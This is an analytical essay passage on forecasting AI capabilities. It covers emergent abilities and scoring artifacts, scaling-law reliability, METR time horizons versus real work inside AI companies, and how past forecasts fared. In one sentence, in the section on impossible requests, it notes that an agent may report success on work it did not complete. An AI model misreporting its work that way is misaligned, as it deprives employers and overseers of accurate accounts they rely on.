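In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the chance of success is *p*^*n*. For 50 steps, this gives:

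| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 60.5% |

On a task that requires 50 correct steps, raising a model's accuracy from 90% to 95% per step raises its score by only 7 percentage points, while going from 95% to 99% raises it by 53. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If the model with 90% accuracy attempted 100 such tasks, it would have a 60% chance of failing them all and seeming to lack the ability altogether.

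The same calculation makes GPT-3's progress in addition look less abrupt. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, the tenfold rise in the score from 8% to 80% corresponds to a rough doubling of accuracy per digit, from about 43% to about 93%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did slightly better than guessing. Many of the reported cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. They found that two all-or-nothing scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities. They also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, just by changing the scoring.

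A jump that results from the scoring method can still matter to users. A model that is 95% accurate on each step is of little use to someone who needs all 50 steps done correctly, and one that is 99% accurate is much more useful. But a forecaster who measures accuracy per step can anticipate that change.

This arithmetic also suggests one way for the time horizon to grow exponentially. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time can complete about 7 steps before its chance of success falls to half. At 95% it can complete about 14, and at 99% about 69. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps, so if the error rate falls by a constant percentage each year, the number of steps grows exponentially. But real tasks don't fit the assumption of independent, equally risky steps very well. Under that assumption, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon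 of nearly 4 hours, but METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 puts it at little more than one hour.

### Jumps that remain after the scoring changes

Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even in small models whose answers were no better than guesses. But they could not tell from the loss at what scale the answers would start to improve.

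Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the explanation directly. They tracked models' scores during training on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, and gave partial credit for the probability a model assigned to the right answer. Scores still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then began to rise at about the same point as ordinary accuracy.

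Chance also affects which abilities a model gains. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add that differed only in their random starting conditions. On sums longer than those in training, the models split into two groups, one much better than the other, even when measured with a continuous score. If 20% of runs learn a skill at one size and 80% at the next, the average rises fairly smoothly, but a company that trains one very large model will see it either learn the skill or not. A forecast for that model should therefore give the probability that it learns the skill, since the average score describes neither group.

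*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous scores and inside models during training. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden rise on a graph is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. The finer measurements they recommend are useful in either case, since they remove artificial jumps and make any real ones easier to identify.

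Even continuous scores can be hard to predict on multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from loss to accuracy for five families of models on twelve benchmarks. On one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose reliably with compute for about 90% of questions. When the score also took the wrong answers' probabilities into account, it rose reliably for 40% of questions. The share fell because extra compute can also make a plausible wrong answer more likely. If the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer's rises from 1% to 5%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

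### How often forecasts from scale work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often task scores follow a simple curve as the loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, varied erratically or showed no trend.

Results also depended on details of the experiment. Two research teams had ten tasks in common, and their results showed different trends on three of them. For example, scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one team's data but followed a clean curve in the other's. Lourie and colleagues also found that measuring the loss on a different collection of text could change which training data seemed better.

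The 61% of tasks that failed the test may still be predictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues looked for one type of curve in existing data, and some of these tasks may follow another. They thought better methods might solve some of the problems. In one case, no trend appeared because the models were too similar in loss.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got much better results by controlling the experiment more tightly. They worked at Apple and trained all their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters. Instead of predicting the loss and then converting it into a score, they predicted accuracy *Q* directly from compute:

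−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^*α*

The researchers used a formula that closely resembles OpenAI's for HumanEval. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing would score zero. They then fitted the formula to smaller models' results and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points. Errors ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

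These conditions were favourable. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and training method the same, and fitted the curve only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing. A factor of 6.7 is also small compared with the growth in training compute over several years, during which companies change their methods considerably. Their success is compatible with the 39% that Lourie and colleagues found, because Krajewski and colleagues asked a narrower question.

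Keeping the training data fixed seems to matter a lot. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities, even when they differ in size, design and how they split text into tokens, provided they learned from the same data. A developer can hold its data fixed during an experiment, but an outside forecaster usually doesn't know what data the next frontier model will learn from.

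Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training. Given the first fifth of a new training run, it predicted the rest with an average error of 2 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 points for logistic curves, even though the curves had the large advantage of being given the true future loss. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

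The network's uncertainty estimates were also good, with its 80% ranges containing the actual result 77.6% of the time. But it forecasts the rest of a training run that has already begun. That helps a developer decide whether to continue the run, but is little use to an outsider trying to predict what a model two generations away will do.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) takes an approach that is more promising for outsiders. It estimates the upper boundary of the scores that models reach after all stages of training, instead of a typical score. Forecasts of frontier models mostly concern that boundary, so the many models that fall below it because of poor data or methods matter less.

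Researchers have forecast some sudden changes. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), they predicted when small models would gain particular abilities by looking for internal mechanisms that form first. They fixed their rule before testing it on two new types of model. The time ranges it predicted contained the true time in all 10 runs for one type and 9 of 10 for the other. They then designed a case in which the early mechanism was useful for a different reason. Looking for that mechanism alone gave a false alarm in all 10 runs where the ability could not develop, but a rule that combined several signs gave none. The method requires someone to name the ability and know its precursors, and nobody has yet shown that it works for frontier models.

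### Can anyone foresee a new kind of ability?

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general argument against such forecasts in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history. He also argued that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery in full would already have made it today. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, and he thought this applied to calculating machines as well as people. AI progress depends on discoveries, so the argument seems to apply to it too.

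But people can predict that a discovery will happen without knowing what it will be. An insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems without knowing what programs it would write. People can also describe an ability long before they know how to build it, as Gordon Bell did with speech recognition in 1960. Popper himself allowed for some social predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under stated conditions.

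His argument is stronger when the forecast depends on what the discovery is. Ge and colleagues see extending the time-horizon trend as a bet on further breakthroughs like reasoning training. Even if the bet is reasonable, we can't tell from the trend line what those breakthroughs will be. Some of the abilities they lead to may be ones nobody has thought to name yet, just as hardly anyone foresaw the Web.

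Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI risk researcher, debated in 2021 how far to trust trend lines. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly steadily on any measure that many people are working hard to improve. He thought a slightly less capable system would come before an extremely capable one and would already have large effects. He therefore expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

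Yudkowsky agreed that every technology has precursors but argued that they need not have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost able to, but it was almost useless as a source of power. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not come close. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which relied largely on known techniques but broke the previous trend. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had noted that Go programs were improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, two years later.

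Christiano answered that evolution did not select for the ability to build spacecraft, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful, so he expected usefulness to rise more smoothly. The Go trend is also a weaker counterexample if it came from a period when developers put much less effort into the game. Extending a straight trend line is reliable only while effort keeps growing as before.

Later evidence favours Christiano on broad measures. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast, but did not jump. A commenter on the forum post *Generalizing from One Trend* also noted that simple trends predicted political and economic events better than pundits did in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research. Yudkowsky's point about effects still stands, because an index can rise steadily past the level at which a system becomes useful or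 dangerous, and the graph does not show where that level is.

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) criticised the habit of assuming that future AI will do the same things as present AI, only better. He accepted that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level, but he thought it seriously underestimates how many new tasks AI will take on. A table of what AI could do, published in 2016 by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which seemed central by 2025.

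Erdil applied this to a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. The calculation assumed that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of those. Because the calculation multiplies these shares, tripling the first would triple the result. Erdil considered 0.7% a reasonable estimate for better versions of existing language models, but not for what AI will be able to do in ten years.

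Erdil proposed starting from the human brain instead. By his estimate, it performs about 10^15 operations a second, or 10^24 over thirty years, and AI developers have already used more than that in a single training run. But they lack an equally good learning method. Evolution found one with at most 10^45 operations, and AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total. Erdil assumed that the amount needed was equally likely to fall anywhere between the developers' total and evolution's on a logarithmic scale. From 10^30 to 10^45 is 15 factors of ten, and he expected developers to cover three of them by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of finding a method as good as the brain's. He halved it to allow for errors in the model, but thought the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 was significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for worse methods with more compute.

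The brain shows that a physical system can do these tasks, which is useful when no AI can yet do them at all. But the 20% depends almost entirely on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 10^40, the same calculation would give 30%. The calculation also doesn't predict the order in which abilities will appear. Erdil argued separately that AI will first match people where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given humans especially efficient methods. He therefore expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than physical movement.

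Erdil's examples are also mostly lists of tasks rather than measured trends. Extending a broad index doesn't assume a fixed list of tasks, because researchers keep adding harder tests to the index. Extrapolation also doesn't always lead to cautious forecasts. The AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts largely extended recent trends and were far more aggressive than Erdil's.

### What can be forecast at each level

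| Level | What a forecaster can reasonably give | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | A figure with a narrow range | Same data and training method |
| Average score on many tasks | A range for the next year or two | No change in the mix of tasks, and few near their ceiling |
| Single task | A range, or a probability of passing some threshold | Smaller models already do better than guessing |
| New kind of ability | Probabilities for named candidates, with some allowance for others | Someone can describe the ability in advance |

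The loss is the easiest measure to forecast but the least useful on its own, since few people outside an AI company need to know it.

An average score is easier to predict than the individual scores because some of the forecast errors cancel. If forecasts for 46 tasks are each typically wrong by 10 points and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average will typically be wrong by only about 1.5 points. In practice, a new training method can raise scores on many tasks at once, so many forecasts can be wrong in the same direction. If the errors for any two tasks have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about 5 points.

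Measuring partial success helps forecast performance on a single task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the current model gets each step right 97% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it will finish the whole task 54% of the time, and halving its error rate would raise that to 74%. Forecasters can test whether mistakes are independent by comparing the 54% with the model's actual completion rate. If current models score zero even with many attempts and partial credit, it is better to estimate the probability that the next model will succeed than to extend a trend line from those scores.

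A new kind of ability has no past scores, so forecasts have to rely on other evidence, such as how much training data exists, whether a program can check the answers, and whether smaller models show any known precursor. Any list of predicted abilities will always be incomplete, so developers also need to test each new model on a wide range of tasks after training, including tasks that earlier models failed.

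## From test results to real work

A forecaster can predict a test score correctly and still misjudge how much useful work a model will do. Readers of METR's time-horizon chart can easily make this mistake because its axis shows hours of human work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often suggest, or say outright, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion holds only if the test tasks resemble the work that knowledge workers do.

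### Why tests favour tasks that a program can mark

Most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as Understanding AI points out. One reason is that a program can mark the results quickly. If a model attempted each of METR's 228 tasks five times, an expert who spent half an hour on each of the 1,140 results would need 570 hours, or about 14 working weeks, and would have to start again for the next model. Tasks are self-contained so that every model starts from the same position, whereas an employee can ask colleagues for help and remembers why the team made earlier decisions.

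Quality control narrows the range of tasks further. Most of the tasks that METR removed or changed in January 2026 had a confusing description, an error in the marking program, or an easy way for a model to pass without doing the work. A good test needs such repairs, but employees often receive confusing instructions, and working out what the manager wants is part of their job.

The same tasks suit reinforcement learning, which has worked well in coding and mathematics because a program can score many attempts by a model. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. If judging a direction takes three months, training gets at most four rounds of feedback a year, even if people try many directions at once.

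Developers can therefore improve models fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score. A rising curve may accurately show progress on those tasks but overstate progress on others.

### METR's tests of judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure some of this other work by including tasks that need judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one task, models designed new evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do), and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

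METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that on tasks with checkable answers, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week.

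Models improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier the best rating was "clearly below the bar". These ratings rank performances but don't measure how far apart they are, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. They also depend on what METR's staff need in their own work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The results are good evidence that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, but not evidence of whether that gap is growing.

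### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argued in November 2026 that tests greatly overstate what AI can do even in AI companies' own research. He based this on the comparison mentioned earlier, in which 80% horizons converted from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those ratios compare estimates for the same models. Naam also estimated the 80% horizon of the frontier as a whole on 1 September, and got 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The second comparison uses a different estimate for the test horizon, so the increase from 33 to 133 is not evidence that the gap is widening.

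OpenAI's method differs from METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI agent to classify whether the company's coding agents succeeded at what researchers asked. OpenAI counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and leaves out those whose outcome is uncertain. That probably removes some of the work that needs the most judgment, so even this measure may favour tasks whose results can be checked.

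On 18 November, OpenAI published figures on how often agents complete tasks without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

Naam took his other figure from Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and the process as a whole had not sped up significantly. This fits a short internal horizon but doesn't confirm one of nine minutes, because slow experiments or a shortage of chips could also hold back the whole process.

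### How much of the gap is real

Naam compares different kinds of work, and horizons can vary widely between them. METR had earlier found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. So METR could have measured its own tasks correctly despite the 33-fold gap.

Agents' success also varies widely by task within OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Google DeepMind researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing a model by a profile of its strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile would be more useful than an average horizon to someone planning to use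 agents for one type of task.

Human intervention also complicates the comparison. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents might have completed some of those tasks without help, since a researcher may correct an agent just to save time.

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections: that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he examined, and that some workplace tasks may be impossible.

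The conversion from the ECI is indirect, but unlikely to explain the whole gap. Under Epoch AI's rule that five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, a 33-fold error would mean the index was wrong by 25 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. We can also skip the conversion and start from the working week that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra. If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about four hours, which is still 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes.

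Anthropic's lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41 either, because each compares a company's own models with work inside that company. The lead might explain part of the larger ratios, which use the whole frontier. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, but that finding rests mainly on test scores, so it doesn't replace the missing figures.

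Impossible tasks could matter much more. An employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to find an effect that does not exist. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier for Claude Opus 4.6, this would shorten the measured 80% horizon by a factor of ten, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.8. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

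An employer still has to deal with impossible requests, particularly if the agent reports success. But failing them is poor evidence that a model lacks ability. Comparing horizons at 50% success would reduce their effect, and giving people a sample of the same requests would show how common impossible ones are.

### Whether the gap is widening

The horizon for real work could be shorter than the test horizon and still grow exponentially. If it were one thirty-third as long but doubled just as fast, it would always be about five doublings behind. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would reach any given length about 18 months after the test horizon did.

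Naam also claims that the gap is growing. He found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If this continues, the delay will keep growing, and that growth matters more for a forecast than the present ratio.

The success rates that The Rundown AI gives for March and October allow a rough check. With METR's formula, in which the odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*, two success rates at different task lengths are enough to calculate both the 50% horizon *h* and the slope *β*. If we treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the results are:

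| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon for real work is growing quickly, though more slowly than METR's. If both rates continued, the gap between the two horizons would double about every 13 months. The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam says.

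But the 80% figures are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than two hours, so they are sensitive to small changes in the results. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months. The 50% horizon would barely change. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

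OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from better choices about what to delegate. Suppose a group of tasks contains only training-run checks, which succeed 79% of the time, and complex inference coding, which succeeds 25% of the time. If the share of checks rose from 10% to 50%, average success would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. A change in the mix can also hide improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same length. Repeating a fixed sample of real tasks with each new model would avoid both problems.

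### What a 50% success rate means for a longer job

Suppose a job has four parts, each of which would take a person an hour, and an agent gets each part right half the time. If every part must be correct and the failures are independent, the agent completes the whole job 0.5^4 of the time, or about 6%. Checking each part and retrying the failures changes the result considerably:

| Method | Each part correct | All four correct |
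|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no check | 50% | 6% |
| Up to 3 attempts, perfect check | 87.5% | 59% |
| Up to 5 attempts, perfect check | 97% | 88% |
| Retry until a result passes, but the check accepts a fifth of the bad ones | 83% | 48% |
| Unlimited attempts, perfect check, but the agent can never do a third of the parts | 67% | 20% |

The fourth row shows why the quality of the check matters. Half of all attempts are good and pass, and a tenth are bad but still pass, so five in six accepted results are correct, however many attempts there are.

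The last row is closer to GPT-5's behaviour near its 50% horizon, where it failed every attempt at about a third of tasks. Retrying doesn't help with those tasks, so a person has to do the parts the agent can't.

Checking also takes time. At 50% success, an agent needs two attempts on average for each part, or eight for the job. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each attempt, checking takes two hours in total, compared with four hours to do the work by hand. If each check takes 30 minutes, the agent saves no time. An agent saves time only if the time to check an attempt, as a fraction of the time to do the work by hand, is less than the agent's success rate. Writing the instructions reduces the saving further. Agents are therefore more likely to save time on software with automatic tests than on research proposals, which may take an expert as long to judge as to write.

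Even in mathematics, checking AI-generated results can be a burden. OpenAI released a collection of them on 6 October 2026. The next day it revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

Agents can still be very useful to someone who checks and corrects their work, even at success rates far too low for unsupervised work. There are signs of this at OpenAI, which valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. One of its internal teams also stopped holding help sessions for researchers as attendance fell, which OpenAI attributed to agents that are good at troubleshooting.

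### Questions to ask before applying a trend

- How much of the work resembles the tested tasks? By Amdahl's law, a worker whose AI did 40% of the job instantly would finish only 1.7 times as fast, and a longer horizon on the same 40% would add nothing.
- What counts as success, and how much help did the AI have? Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so this doesn't mean that 26% of the work needed no people.
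- What success rate does the job require, and what does a mistake cost? A programmer can discard a bad draft, but a payroll department cannot pay half its staff correctly.
- Which step would limit the whole process? OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning made up a minimal part of its agents' output up to August. Employees interviewed for the November report still criticised the agents' research judgment, though they credited them with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.
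- Has anyone measured the trend on the work itself? Even a small fixed sample of real tasks, with results from several dates, would show whether test scores and useful work are growing at the same rate.
- In a forecast of risk, is one success enough to cause harm? An attacker who can retry cheaply and see at once what worked does not need a reliable model. With a 5% chance per attempt, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once 99% of the time. By contrast, a company that lets an agent manage its database needs to know how often the agent makes a serious mistake on routine tasks, which a 50% horizon does not measure.

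## How trend-based forecasts have scored

Forecasters have published many dated, numerical predictions about AI since 2021, and we can now check many of them. Forecasts of test scores were usually too low. Those that were too high came mostly from company leaders and people who expected progress to speed up sooner than it did.

### Early forecasts of test scores

In 2021 a group led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model scored 6.9%. The median forecast was 52% by 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. A Google model scored 50.3% in 2022, about three years early. Steinhardt discussed the miss in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022).

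MATH was new and had hardly any past scores, so forecasters had no trend to extend. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt's review of the forecasts, suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as much as on MATH. The commenter chose this example after the MATH result was known, so the match may be luck.

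Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) evaluates them. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle, where a good forecaster's results should often fall.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, with 169 participants. About half were subject experts and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened:

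| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So their low forecasts for AI did not come from a general belief that technology improves slowly.

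### A survey of forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, 421 people predicted how AI would do over the following year in a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had fairly junior jobs in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

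| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
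| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Many forecasters who explained their Cybench forecasts argued that the test was hard rather than extending its trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters expected scores to climb the steep part of an S-curve and end near 90%, but progress slowed sooner than they expected.

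The revenue forecast failed for a different reason. Many respondents did extend a trend, but the trend was too low. They usually assumed growth of two to three times a year, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. The starting value, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was also out of date, but even threefold growth from the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

### Forecasts that were too high

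The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, included enough numerical predictions for its creators to grade it themselves. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

Progress in the scenario was too fast on some measures and too slow on others. The scenario put the top SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was 74.5%. Its leading company was worth $500 billion in June, about four months before OpenAI reached that value. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.

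The overall grade depends on how the results are averaged. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives an average pace of 75%. Seven of them concerned compute, so the AI Futures Project preferred to average by category to keep compute from dominating, which gave 58 to 66%. The grade for the time horizon is even less certain. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

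*AI 2027* placed the rise from automated coding to superintelligence in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would fall 28 to 44 months after, from August 2027 to December 2028. These dates assume that the ratio stays the same, but the scenario's curves get steeper and those of actual progress may not. The scenario also described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, and their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% is not by itself evidence that their full forecast was too fast.

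Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably convincing, which made it plausible that the 50% time horizon would reach 8 hours by August as companies greatly increased reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. In response, Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

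To correct for an earlier forecast that was too fast, Greenblatt also predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years, which turned out to be too slow. Starting from GPT-5, it gives a time horizon of about 15 hours in November 2026. METR reported a working week for checkable tasks that month, well over twice as long, though it had changed its tasks by then.

Self-driving cars are an older example. A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* recalled that in almost every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had predicted full autonomy within about a year. Musk did not base these predictions on a measured series, so they are weak evidence of how a trend line would have done. They do show that a forecaster can keep making the same forecast after it has repeatedly proved too optimistic.

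### Forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours.

Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied slightly less than 20 hours, and that she had raised this a little because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the estimate alone did not prove her wrong. She gave more weight to results on individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

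METR's November measurements suggest that her January median was too low. If we count a week as 40 working hours, the result is at her 80th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should see results at least that high one time in five, so her range may still have been reasonable.

In March, Cotra raised her guess for the time horizon at the end of the year to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high unless newer models do much better. She also doubted that METR could measure such long horizons, or that they would mean much. People can usually divide a month of work into pieces, so a model that could handle 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any length. If she is right, nobody will be able to score long-range forecasts of the time horizon properly.

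The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made a similar forecast for the 80% horizon. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

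Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts for the same panel along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast from experts or superforecasters, but AI reached 53% a year ahead of his date. His forecast of a 6-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track in October. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion, may have been too high. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

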